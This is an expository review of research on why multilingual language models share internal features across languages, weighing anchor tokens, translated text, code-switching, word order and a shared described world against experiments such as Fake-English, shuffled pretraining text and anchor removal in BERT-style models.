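# Why Language Models Share Features Across Languages: Translated Text, Shared Tokens and Code-Switching as Explanations

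## Shared features across languages and the rival explanations

Multilingual language models, which are neural networks trained on text in several languages, often represent a meaning in the same way whatever the language. A well-known example is Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) found a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In all six sentences, this pattern was more active on average than any of the millions of others. Shared spelling cannot explain much of this, because the Chinese name translates the words "golden" and "gate", and the Greek name imitates the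 English sounds in Greek letters.

Such a pattern is a shared feature, meaning a direction, neuron or dictionary element inside a model that responds to the same meaning in more than one language. The bridge feature's label needs some care. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other landmarks, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also found highly similar features across languages in models they had trained themselves, including some trained without any English.

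The cause of shared features is less clear. A model may use the same feature for a bridge in English and Korean because both languages describe a world with that bridge in it. Or the training text may link the two languages through translations, names with the same spelling, or pages that mix the two. The first explanation must hold for shared features to be evidence that the world itself shapes the concepts a learner forms.

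### Tokens, embeddings and training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. If "dog" is 911 and German "Hund" is 4812, the numbers don't show that the words mean the same thing. The model has to learn this, if it does at all, from the contexts in which each number appears.

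For every number the model stores a list of several hundred values, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these lists and mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so that "bank" ends up with different values beside "river" than beside "loan". The list at any given layer is a vector, a point in a space of many dimensions, and it is what researchers mean by the representation of a token. They usually look for features as directions in this space. Templeton and colleagues found theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

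$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. The largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

All the values in a model start out random, and pretraining adjusts them step by step until the model predicts text well. A masked language model such as BERT predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) select 15 percent of the tokens in a passage. They mask most of these, leave a tenth of them unchanged and replace another tenth with random words, which may come from the other language. An autoregressive model such as GPT predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Most of the early experiments on sharing used masked models, and *Towards a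 Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, a review by Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), describes autoregressive models as relatively unexplored.

Multilingual BERT, which Google pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages with one common vocabulary, prompted the search for causes. The model had no language labels in its input and no training objective that rewarded similar representations for translations. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) showed that it could nevertheless transfer skills from one language to another.

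### The explanations and what each predicts

Wu and colleagues name four factors that might explain the shared features: similar subject matter, shared vocabulary, shared parameters and similarity between the languages. Philippy and colleagues sort the literature under five headings, including model architecture and training settings. Both lists are organized by what an experimenter can vary, and neither includes the world that the texts describe. A list of causes looks a little different, and each cause implies its own prediction about what happens when an experimenter removes it.

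Pires and colleagues proposed anchor tokens as an explanation. These are tokens that occur in the text of both languages. Wu and colleagues give "DNA" and "Paris" as examples, and numbers and web addresses are also anchors. "Paris" has a single embedding, which both English and French sentences adjust. Words that appear near "Paris" in either language have to fit that embedding, so their embeddings move towards a common region of the space, and so do those of the words near them. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) measure overlap by dividing the number of tokens common to two collections of text by the number that occur in either. If anchors are the cause, two languages with disjoint vocabularies (no text tokens in common) should share few or no features, and adding anchors should increase the sharing.

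A second link between languages is parallel text, meaning text together with its translation. According to *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), developers commonly add it to the training data because they believe it increases sharing. When a sentence and its translation appear in the same passage, the first helps the model predict the second, and it helps most if the two have matching representations. Removing translations should therefore reduce sharing, and adding more should increase it. This prediction is weaker for translations in separate documents, such as a Bible in each language, because the model never sees the two versions together. The model can still benefit from them, because a word and its translation appear alongside corresponding words in each verse.

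Code-switching is the use of two languages within one sentence or document. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) is inspired by infants in multilingual homes, who mix words from several languages when they speak. Forum posts and language lessons on the web also mix languages. A sentence like "I left my Schlüssel at home" puts a German noun where thousands of English sentences have "keys", and a model that has to predict both words from the same context will tend to give them similar vectors. If so, deleting mixed-language pages should reduce sharing. This is hard to test separately from the effect of translation because some text, such as phrase books, is both code-switched and parallel, so deleting one kind also removes some of the other.

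Languages resemble each other in form even without any such contact. All of them have a few very frequent words and a great many rare ones, and many put subject, verb and object in the same order. Wu and colleagues cite an older finding that embeddings trained separately for two languages had such similar shapes that a tiny dictionary, in one case only the numerals, was enough to align them. If similar grammar and word statistics explain the sharing, scrambling the word order of one language should reduce it even though every word keeps its meaning, while removing anchors should hardly matter.

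Comparable corpora cover similar topics without being translations of each other, as Wikipedia does in two languages. Texts on similar topics use words with similar meanings in similar combinations, which could lead a model to share features across languages. If this explanation is right, a model trained on an English encyclopedia and Russian text from the general web should share less than one trained on encyclopedias in both languages.

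Limited model capacity may also contribute to shared features. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, suggest that a model with few parameters has to reuse them, so it handles structure common to two languages with the same parameters. With parameters to spare, it could model each language separately. Consistent with this, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, report that neurons specific to one language give way to shared ones during pretraining. If capacity matters, a much larger model, or one with separate layers for each language, should share less. But limited capacity could only explain why a model merges features, not why it matches "dog" with "Hund" rather than with "Tisch", so this explanation always needs one of the others.

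The last explanation is that both languages describe the same world. Korean and English texts both describe bridges as spanning water and carrying traffic, and a model that predicts either language well has to keep track of such facts. If this explanation is right, sharing should persist without anchors, translations and mixed pages, and should shrink if the two languages described worlds with different contents. The explanation overlaps with the one from word statistics, because the world produces many of those statistics. For example, words for water occur near words for drinking because people drink water. Grammar is easier to separate from the world, because an experimenter can change the word order without changing the facts.

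### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The one-world explanation is a special case of a broader conjecture, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It starts from the physical claim that, for most systems, only a small summary of what happens inside the system matters far away from it. These summaries are roughly the objects and concepts that people use, so many different kinds of learner should arrive at approximately the same ones. Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses trees as an example. The position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything at a distance, so the concept "tree" leaves it out, and neural networks of quite different designs turn out to have a simple internal marker for trees. Wentworth calls the hypothesis an empirical claim that needs testing. Two models that each learn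 one language test it directly because they are separate learners. A single multilingual model is one learner with several sources of evidence, so how strongly its shared features support the hypothesis depends on whether those sources are independent.

### Witnesses and copies

Two newspapers that report the same number of injured in a fire are better evidence than one, unless the second paper copied the first. Languages are witnesses in the same sense. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply a theorem that makes the condition exact. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between them if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

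$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once you know the bias, knowing one roll doesn't help you predict the next. A variable $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if you can work it out from any single observation, as you can work out a bike's colour from any small patch in a picture of it. The theorem states that any redundant variable $\Lambda'$ is a function of any mediating variable $\Lambda$, because information can reach both observations only through $\Lambda$.

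Wentworth and Lorell use this to show when two learners' concepts translate into each other, but it also applies to languages. Let $X_1$ be English text, $X_2$ Korean text and $\Lambda$ the state of the world. If the Korean authors wrote from their own knowledge, anything a model can recover from each text on its own is a fact about the world. If they translated from English, the equation fails because the two texts also share the English author's mistakes, emphasis and choice of subject, and a shared feature may come from those.

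The Golden Gate sentences show how easily this happens. The Vietnamese one gives the strait's width as "one mile", followed by 1.6 km in brackets. Vietnam uses the metric system, so the sentence very probably derives from an American original. If much of a model's Vietnamese training text has similar origins, it provides less independent evidence than its volume suggests.

A second difficulty is that these results do little to distinguish the explanations. Multilingual BERT learned from Wikipedias that have shared names and numerals, similar topics, partly similar grammar, and some translated articles and foreign phrases, and it used a single set of parameters for every language. Every explanation on the list therefore predicts that its skills will carry over between languages. A result $E$ shifts belief between two hypotheses only as far as the ratio $P(E \mid H_1)/P(E \mid H_2)$ differs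 from one, and here it is close to one for any pair. The same is true of the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Because that model is proprietary, outsiders also cannot remove the translations from its training text and train it again. Researchers therefore rely on smaller models, in which they can remove or add one tie between languages at a time.

Even then, one of the ties, comparable topics, is hard to remove cleanly. People may write about the same topics because editors keep to a common list of articles, or because they live in the same world and encounter the same things. In a comment under his post on the hypothesis, Wentworth concedes that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would probably never encounter snow and so never use the concept. Texts from such an island would differ in topic from Finnish texts because their authors' surroundings differed. So if feature sharing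 falls when an experimenter gives two languages unrelated subject matter, the result fits both the comparable-topics explanation and the one-world explanation.

Common surroundings also don't guarantee common concepts. A commenter under the same post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by following the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Western anthropologists knew the same ocean but struggled to understand the navigators' descriptions, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above.

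### How researchers measure sharing

Researchers measure feature sharing across languages in several ways, and a change in training can affect one measure but not the others. The most common measure is zero-shot transfer, in which researchers train the model on a task in one language, usually English, and test it in another without giving it any task examples in that second language.

The usual task comes from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*. The model receives two sentences and has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". The designers drew 250 sentences from each of ten English sources and had workers write three partners for each sentence, one per answer, which makes 7,500 pairs. Because the three answers are equally common, guessing is right about 33 percent of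 the time. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, including French, Swahili and Urdu. As a check, bilingual annotators relabelled samples and recovered the original answer for 85 percent of the English pairs and 83 percent of the French.

XNLI's sentences are all translations from English, so the test is itself parallel text and, as its designers acknowledge, does not measure cultural differences. Models can also use shortcuts to answer it. In every language it covers, a word for "no", "not" or "never" is one of the two best clues to a contradiction, and on comparable English data a system that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 53 percent. A score of 45 percent in a new language might therefore reflect little more than a shared feature for negation.

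In named-entity recognition, the model marks which words belong to the name of a person, place or organisation. The score, F1, is $2pr/(p+r)$, where precision $p$ is the share of marked names that are right and recall $r$ is the share of real names that the model found. Guessing scores close to zero. Names often look alike across languages, as Pires and colleagues point out, so anchor tokens have the best chance of helping directly in this task.

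Other measures are computed directly from the vectors, without the task. For translation retrieval, Dufter and Schütze take $m$ sentences with their translations, average the token vectors of each sentence, and check whether each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its own translation. The retrieval accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over both directions, and chance is $1/m$. Pires and colleagues use a more forgiving version with 5,000 sentence pairs, in which they first shift all the English vectors by the average difference between the two languages. Two languages can therefore score high on this version even if they occupy separate regions of the space, provided the regions have the same shape.

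"Nearest" often means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers use the cosine of translation pairs to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's internal representations of sentences or words with the same meaning match (not the alignment of AI with human values). The raw cosine is a very poor measure on its own, because in many models all vectors crowd into a narrow cone (anisotropy). *IsoScore* (2021) cites cases where even random pairs average close to 1. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh points out that if random word pairs average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 means the two words are less alike than average, and he corrects for this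 by subtracting the random-pair average. For translations, the right baseline is unrelated sentences from the same two languages, because any overall difference between the languages then affects both figures. If translations average 0.95 and unrelated pairs average 0.94, the gap is only 0.01, but if unrelated pairs average 0.30, the gap is strong evidence of alignment. Retrieval needs this correction less because it uses only the order of the candidates, which doesn't change if all their similarities are raised by the same amount.

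## English rewritten in an invented script

Pires and colleagues proposed the anchor-token explanation only as a hypothesis, at the end of their paper. They tested whether transfer gets worse when two languages share fewer tokens, but they did not remove the anchors from multilingual BERT's training text in any experiment.

Pires and colleagues tested named-entity recognition, where a model that has learned from English examples that "Berlin" is a place can recognise the same string in German. For every pair among 16 languages, they measured the overlap between the tokens of the names in the training examples and those in the test examples. The F1 score of a BERT trained only on English text fell as the overlap shrank, and was near zero where the scripts differed. Multilingual BERT's scores were flat over a wide range of overlaps, and language pairs with almost no overlap still scored between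 40 and 70 percent. The English model could process foreign text to some degree. With training examples in the test language, it reached 73 percent in German, 84 in Dutch and 82 in Spanish, not far from an earlier specialised system.

So multilingual BERT does more than recognise names that were labelled in its training examples. But the plot measures overlap between names in the task examples, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about pretraining, which concerns anchors in the pretraining text. English and Korean names can share no tokens even though the two Wikipedias share many numerals, web addresses and Latin abbreviations.

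Their results across scripts have the same limitation. In part-of-speech tagging, a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. After training on labelled Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, multilingual BERT tagged 91 percent of Hindi words correctly without any labelled examples in Hindi's Devanagari script. Accuracy was 87 percent from English to Bulgarian, but only 49 percent from English to Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspect that word order explains the difference, since English and Bulgarian put the verb before the object and Japanese puts it last. Their averages over many languages support this only partly. Accuracy averaged 82 percent between languages with English's order and 67 percent from those languages to verb-final ones, but transfer from verb-final languages averaged 64 percent to either group.

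Pires and colleagues also tested the model on sentences that mix Hindi and English, both with the Hindi spelled in Latin letters, as the writers had typed it, and with the Hindi restored to Devanagari by annotators. When trained on separate Hindi and English examples, the model tagged 87 percent of the words correctly in the Devanagari version, close to the 91 percent it reached when trained on mixed sentences. In the Latin version it tagged 50 percent correctly, well below the 77 percent of an earlier system designed to handle transliteration. The Latin version shares more tokens with English, but that overlap can mislead, since "the" means "were" and "main" means "I" in Hindi spelled this way. Pires and colleagues conclude that the model needs pretraining on a language in the same written form it will have to process.

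### Overlap and relatedness

Wu and Dredze's *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) gave more support to the overlap explanation. According to a 2023 review by Philippy and colleagues, it covered more tasks but fewer languages than Pires and colleagues did, and found that multilingual BERT transfers better between languages that share more tokens. The review lists three studies that found such a correlation and four that did not. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) still described the evidence as unclear.

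One problem is that shared tokens are a by-product of relatedness. Spanish and English share many tokens because they use the same alphabet, English borrowed heavily from Latin and French, and their speakers have been in contact for centuries. For much the same reasons, the two languages have similar word order and their Wikipedias cover many of the same people and places. Hindi differs from English in all these respects. Any plot of transfer against token overlap therefore also reflects differences in grammar, geography and subject matter, and adding more pairs of real languages doesn't separate these factors. Philippy and colleagues think this explains some of the conflicting results, since the low-overlap pairs that Pires and colleagues used mostly differed in word order too.

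Comparing languages by word order has the same defect. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*, point out that most European languages put the verb before the object and most Central Asian languages put it after. If transfer is better within the first group, the cause could be anything else that European languages have in common.

### Fake-English

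Measuring the effect of shared tokens alone requires two languages that differ only in their tokens. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) created such a pair by adding a large constant to the code number that computers use to store each character in the English Wikipedia. Every letter, digit and punctuation mark became a character that no other Wikipedia uses. "Dog" turned into three strange symbols, but they still appeared near the symbols for "bark" and "leash". The result, called Fake-English, is an altered copy, meaning an artificial language made by changing one property of a real one (here, the script). The model cannot undo the shift by arithmetic, because it receives only token numbers, which are unrelated to the character codes.

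They then pretrained BERT models from scratch on two languages at a time, using a gigabyte each of the English, Spanish and Russian Wikipedias and all of the Hindi one. A model trained on only two languages has no third language to connect them indirectly, as a model trained on 104 might. They fine-tuned each model, training it further on task examples in English or Fake-English, and tested it in the other language. Guessing scores 33.3 percent on XNLI.

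| Test language | XNLI, English | XNLI, Fake-English | Entity F1, English | Entity F1, Fake-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 |

The Fake-English models lost only about 2 to 4 percent of the English models' margin over guessing, whereas they should have been close to guessing if sharing depended on common text tokens. Even that loss may be partly noise. K and colleagues give no spread for the XNLI scores, but in a side experiment they gave each language its own end-of-sentence marker. They expected this to make no difference, yet the Spanish score rose from 70.9 to 72.2.

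The entity scores, averaged over five runs, fit the anchor explanation even less well. Spanish shares far more names with English than Russian does, yet the Spanish score didn't fall when the names stopped matching. Only the Russian score fell by a statistically significant amount, 2.9 points.

The Hindi scores are weaker evidence than they look because English and Hindi use different scripts and so shared few tokens even before English was rewritten, as Philippy and colleagues point out. That leaves Spanish as the main test, but its basic word order is much like that of English. Shared tokens could still matter for languages that differ in word order, a possibility that Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan later tested with altered copies of languages.

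K and colleagues also trained a model on English and Fake-English, a copy of English in an invented script. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, the model scored 78.0 percent on XNLI in Fake-English and 77.5 percent in ordinary English. The token numbers don't link a word to its copy, so the model must have matched the two languages through the contexts in which their words occur.

Transfer this good doesn't show that the model treats the two languages as one. K and colleagues also tested XNLI pairs that mixed them. Accuracy was 57.9 percent when the first sentence was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish, and 61.1 percent when the order was reversed, compared with 70.9 percent for all-Spanish pairs and 78.5 percent for all-Fake-English pairs. If both languages activated the same features, the mixed pairs should have scored between the two single-language results. K and colleagues suggest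 that the model's predictions depend partly on matching words between the sentences, which would work less well across languages. The drop could also occur if the languages occupied separate but similarly shaped regions of the model's representation space. A rule learned in one region could then work in the other, even if direct comparisons between them failed. Some of the drop may also be due to fine-tuning, which included no mixed pairs.

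The same paper also has evidence on whether limited capacity explains the sharing. If a shortage of parameters forced models to share, the smallest should transfer best. K and colleagues trained models of different sizes on Fake-English and Russian and measured transfer by the gap between the two XNLI scores, with a narrower gap meaning better transfer. Among 12-layer models, the gap was 18.9 points at 4 million parameters, 13.3 at 133 million and 14.2 at 283 million. The Russian score barely changed between the last two. Depth made more difference. With the total held near 135 million parameters, the gap shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24. The smallest models were also much worse at Fake-English, so they may have had less to transfer, but these results don't suggest that limited capacity causes the sharing.

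### Shuffled sentences and random words

Since the models transferred without shared text tokens, K and colleagues looked for the cause in what Fake-English and the other languages still had in common, starting with word order. They swapped 25, 50 or 100 percent of all possible pairs of tokens in each pretraining sentence, in both languages. They left the sentences for fine-tuning and testing in their normal order.

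The shuffling was more severe than these percentages suggest. A sentence of 20 tokens contains 190 pairs, so the 25 percent setting means about 47 swaps. If the pairs are chosen randomly, fewer than one token in 200 would be left out of every swap. This may be why the entity scores fell so sharply at the lowest setting, from 62.9 to 24.8 for Hindi and from 54.2 to 23.6 for Russian.

In a second experiment they removed nearly everything except word frequency. They counted how often each word occurs in the target language and built a corpus of sentences by drawing words at random in those proportions. Frequent words in one language tend to translate into frequent words in another, so a model could in principle use a word's frequency rank as a clue to its meaning. The next table compares intact text with the most strongly shuffled text and with the random words. Fake-English is the other language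 in every comparison.

| Test language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, shuffled | XNLI, frequencies only | F1, intact | F1, shuffled | F1, frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 | 62.6 | 39.4 | 15.0 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 | 62.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 54.2 | 16.3 | 5.7 |

Word frequencies alone clearly aren't enough. This is a modest finding, because a model that has never processed a real Spanish sentence could hardly judge what follows from one, no matter how well it had matched the vocabularies. The experiment also doesn't show whether frequencies help when other clues are present.

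The shuffling results are harder to interpret because scrambling the pretraining text damages how well a model learns each language as well as the match between them. K and colleagues report only the scores in the target language. Without the Fake-English scores, we can't tell how much of Hindi's fall from 62.9 to 2.9 is a failure to share features across languages and how much is a failure to learn what names look like in any language. Entity recognition relies heavily on neighbouring words, so shuffling would probably hurt it in a single language too.

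The Spanish model still scored 62.5 percent on XNLI, 29 points above guessing, when its word order was scrambled in pretraining. Shuffling a sentence doesn't change which words occur together in it. "Bridge" remains in the same sentence as "river" and "traffic", and Spanish "puente" remains with "río" and "tráfico". K and colleagues recognise this and propose such co-occurrence as a subject for further work.

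### What "structural similarity" includes

K and colleagues attribute the remaining transfer to "structural similarity". They define a language's structure as every property that doesn't depend on its script, such as morphology (how words change form), word order and word frequency. Their evidence is that Fake-English transfers better to Spanish than to Hindi or Russian, although it shares no text tokens with any of them. The smaller Hindi Wikipedia may partly explain the weaker transfer to Hindi.

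They concede that the definition is obscure and leave it to others to break it down. It is vague because structure means whatever remains after the character shift, including the subject matter of the text. If English and Spanish writers both mention rivers when they write about bridges, that pattern doesn't depend on the script, so it counts as structure, even though it arises because bridges cross rivers. The term therefore covers both grammar and the facts that texts describe, so the finding that structural similarity is crucial fits both the one-world explanation and the one from grammar and word statistics.

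To study the components of linguistic structure separately, Chai and colleagues gave each language its own vocabulary and altered only the English side. They first reversed particular word orders, for example by putting English verbs after their objects, as Hindi does. XNLI scores in six target languages changed by little more than a point at most, which suggests that the order of elements such as verb and object matters very little.

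They then scrambled sentences in two ways. The first shuffles the phrases, and the words within each phrase, but keeps each phrase together. "The old woman fed the grey cat" might become "fed cat grey the woman the old", where the adjectives stay in the same phrase as their nouns. The second shuffles all the words freely, so "grey" may land beside "woman". The first method lowered Spanish XNLI accuracy from 78.1 to 76.4 percent. The second lowered it to 39.8 percent, while English accuracy fell only from 84.0 to 70.5 percent. The English score, a comparison that K and colleagues lacked, shows that most of the damage was to transfer. Preserving a quarter of the phrase groupings was enough to keep Spanish accuracy at 74.2 percent.

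Chai and colleagues conclude that composition, or how words group into phrases and phrases into sentences, is the key to transfer, and that co-occurrence contributes little. Their claim about composition is better supported than their claim about co-occurrence. In the experiment by K and colleagues, Spanish kept 62.5 percent after full shuffling, far more than the 39.8 that Chai and colleagues found. This is probably because K and colleagues scrambled both languages, leaving them equally disordered, while Chai and colleagues scrambled only English, making it unlike Spanish. Chai and colleagues also fine-tuned on scrambled English and tested on normal Spanish, so their low score may reflect this mismatch as much as any special role for phrases.

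The result also depends on the measure. Chai and colleagues tested translation retrieval with up to 1,000 candidates, where chance is 0.1 percent. After free shuffling of the English, Spanish retrieval was still 37.0 percent, down from 82.2, and Hindi retrieval was 15.7 percent, down from 60.6. The languages shared no vocabulary and the English had no usable word order, so co-occurrence can align many sentences even when XNLI accuracy is close to chance.

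*What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) also gives some support for co-occurrence. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on 15 languages and tested whether the nearest vector to an English word was its translation's. With 200,000 sentences per language, BERT did worse than older methods that give each word one fixed vector, but with a million it did far better. When they cut the larger training set into slices of 20 tokens, without reducing the total, much of BERT's advantage disappeared. They infer that the model also learns from words that occur together over long stretches of text. The slices contained the same anchors as the full text, but each anchor had fewer words around it to influence, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

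Liu and colleagues also found that nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs align somewhat better than grammatical words such as prepositions. They scored alignment by averaging one divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a perfect score is 1. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs scored 0.51, and grammatical words scored 0.46. The one-world explanation would predict a difference in this direction, because "river" refers to something outside the language and "of" does not. But the difference is small, and grammatical words are also harder to translate one for one.

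### Ties that the new script leaves in place

The character shift breaks the link through code-switched text as well as the link through shared words, because it applies to the whole English Wikipedia, including any Spanish that the articles quote. In an article that begins "Seville (Spanish: Sevilla)", both names turn into invented symbols, and neither matches anything in the Spanish text. English film titles in the Spanish Wikipedia keep their Latin letters, but the English text no longer uses those letters, so the titles match nothing in it. The small drop in XNLI scores therefore counts against code-switching as an explanation too, at least for Wikipedia, where mixed text is probably rarer than in web forums.

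Fake-English and Spanish still shared one kind of token, the markers that BERT adds to every input. It puts one at the start, one after each sentence, and one in place of each masked token. These markers are extremely frequent, so they could act as anchors. The experiment that gave each language its own end-of-sentence marker addresses this only partly, because the languages still shared the start and mask markers. Dufter and Schütze later separated these as well, in much smaller models.

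Subject matter is a larger gap, because a new script doesn't change what the articles are about. The English and Spanish Wikipedias both cover photosynthesis, Napoleon and the World Cup, and some Spanish articles are translations of English ones. A Fake-English article and the Spanish translation of its original are still parallel text, although in separate documents. The problem could be worse for English and its copy, since any article that appeared in both versions would come with a perfect word-for-word translation. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, avoided this in their experiments with copies of English by assigning each passage at random to only one copy.

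The results also show only that anchors are unnecessary when the other ties are present. Even if anchors could link two languages on their own, removing them would change nothing as long as the other ties were also sufficient. Anchors might help a lot when two languages have little subject matter in common, or too little text for the model to match them from context. Fake-English can't test this, because everything except its script comes from a large, well-edited encyclopedia.

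K and colleagues trained only masked language models, and the same method has given different results with autoregressive ones. Schäfer and colleagues found that GPT-style models share little between two equally common copies of English, and more when one copy dominates. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model on English text with evidence for the rule that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. They then continued training on English text without that evidence. When this second text used a separate set of token numbers, the model did not apply the rule to it.

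## Removing identical words and separating layers

K and colleagues removed all the anchors and had both languages share every layer of the model. Wu and colleagues, working at the same time, varied the number of anchors and also gave each language some layers of its own. They wanted to know whether the correlation between shared tokens and transfer in multilingual BERT was causal. In the doctoral thesis *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), Shijie Wu reports that in four of five tasks, all except XNLI, transfer had a correlation above 0.5 with the percentage of test tokens that also occur in the English training examples. Wu nevertheless concludes from the experiments below that the overlap isn't the cause.

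Each model was an eight-layer masked language model pretrained on English and either French, Russian or Chinese. For each of three tasks (XNLI, named-entity recognition and dependency parsing), Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on English examples and tested it in the other language. In parsing, the model must find the word that each word depends on and name the relation, for example that "dog" is the subject of "barked". The parsing score is the percentage of words for which it gets both right. Each result is the average of the two best fine-tuning settings, with no measure of spread, so differences of about a point mean little.

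### Fewer anchors and more anchors

The default model has one tokenizer, built from text in both languages. To remove the anchors, Wu and colleagues built a separate tokenizer for each language and put a language prefix on every vocabulary entry. "Paris" becomes something like "en-Paris" in English text and "fr-Paris" in French text. These entries have different token numbers and so different embeddings. The prefixes presumably also stop quoted foreign words from linking the two languages, as the invented script of Fake-English does.

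The comparison model had separate tokenizers but no prefixes, so identical strings shared an embedding. The table gives averages over the three language pairs, calculated from the 2020 conference version of the paper.

| Training condition | XNLI | Entity F1 | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (one joint tokenizer) | 70.2 | 68.1 | 52.9 |
| Separate tokenizers, anchors kept | 70.3 | 64.8 | 52.8 |
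| Separate tokenizers, no anchors | 69.1 | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Extra anchors from a dictionary | 72.0 | 67.5 | 53.1 |
| English Wikipedia, other language from the web | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50.4 |

Removing the anchors lowered scores by about one point on XNLI and parsing. On entity recognition, where identical names should help most, the score without anchors was 2.5 points below the default. Most of that drop seems to come from the change of tokenizer, because the model with separate tokenizers lost even more while keeping its anchors. But a joint tokenizer probably also cuts the two languages into more of the same pieces, so some of the drop from changing the tokenizer could still be an effect of overlap.

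The languages differed in ways the averages don't show. French is the only one of the three that uses the Latin alphabet, so it had the most anchors to lose. Without them, its scores fell from 74.0 to 72.1 on XNLI, from 76.8 to 74.0 on entities and from 73.0 to 72.3 on parsing. The average entity score rose only because Russian gained 1.6 points and Chinese 3.8. It's hard to see why losing a few Latin abbreviations and numerals would improve Chinese entity recognition by that much, so the Chinese gain is probably noise and gives a rough idea of how large the noise is. French scores fell on all three tasks, which suggests that anchors do help a little where there are many of them. Even so, French kept about 95 percent of its XNLI margin over guessing.

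All three languages usually put the verb before the object, as English does. Later work found that overlap matters most when word orders differ, so Philippy and colleagues think this similarity explains why the anchors mattered so little here.

The condition without anchors also did not fully separate the two languages, because the random words that replace some tokens during pretraining could come from the other language. About 1.5 percent of the tokens in an English passage were random, and some of those were French. These French words were unrelated to the meaning of the passage, but they put tokens of both languages in the same context. The thesis calls them accidental anchor points. Wu and colleagues removed them only in the experiments with separate layers.

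They also ran the opposite test, adding anchors. They replaced each training word that appeared in a bilingual dictionary with a translation 30 percent of the time, changing at most 15 percent of the words in a batch. An English sentence about a river might then contain the Chinese word for "water". The added anchors raised Chinese XNLI accuracy to 72.1 percent, compared with 68.9 for the model with separate tokenizers and 68.3 for the default. Russian gained one or two points and French almost nothing. Chinese, which shares the fewest natural anchors with English, gained the most, as the anchor explanation predicts.

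But these extra anchors are quite different from "DNA" or "Paris". They come from a dictionary that pairs words with the same meaning, and inserting them turns ordinary text into code-switched text, which later experiments study in its own right. The gain therefore shows that a model can use a direct link between languages when it has one, but not that names and numerals provide much of a link in ordinary training text. On entities, the extra anchors didn't beat the default on average, because French fell by 3.7 points while Chinese rose by 3.2.

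### An encyclopedia in one language and web pages in the other

The last row of the table shows a test of the comparable-topics explanation. Wu and colleagues kept the English Wikipedia but replaced the other language's Wikipedia with an equally large random sample of web pages.

Transfer fell by 1.4 points on XNLI, 2.5 on parsing and 6.2 on entities. The entity result has a simple explanation that doesn't involve sharing. The French and Russian test sentences for entities come from Wikipedia, and the models' training data in those languages included no text of that kind. The Russian entity score dropped from 60.9 to 49.6. The Chinese entity test doesn't come from Wikipedia, and its score fell by only 1.7. French XNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 73.6 to 74.2.

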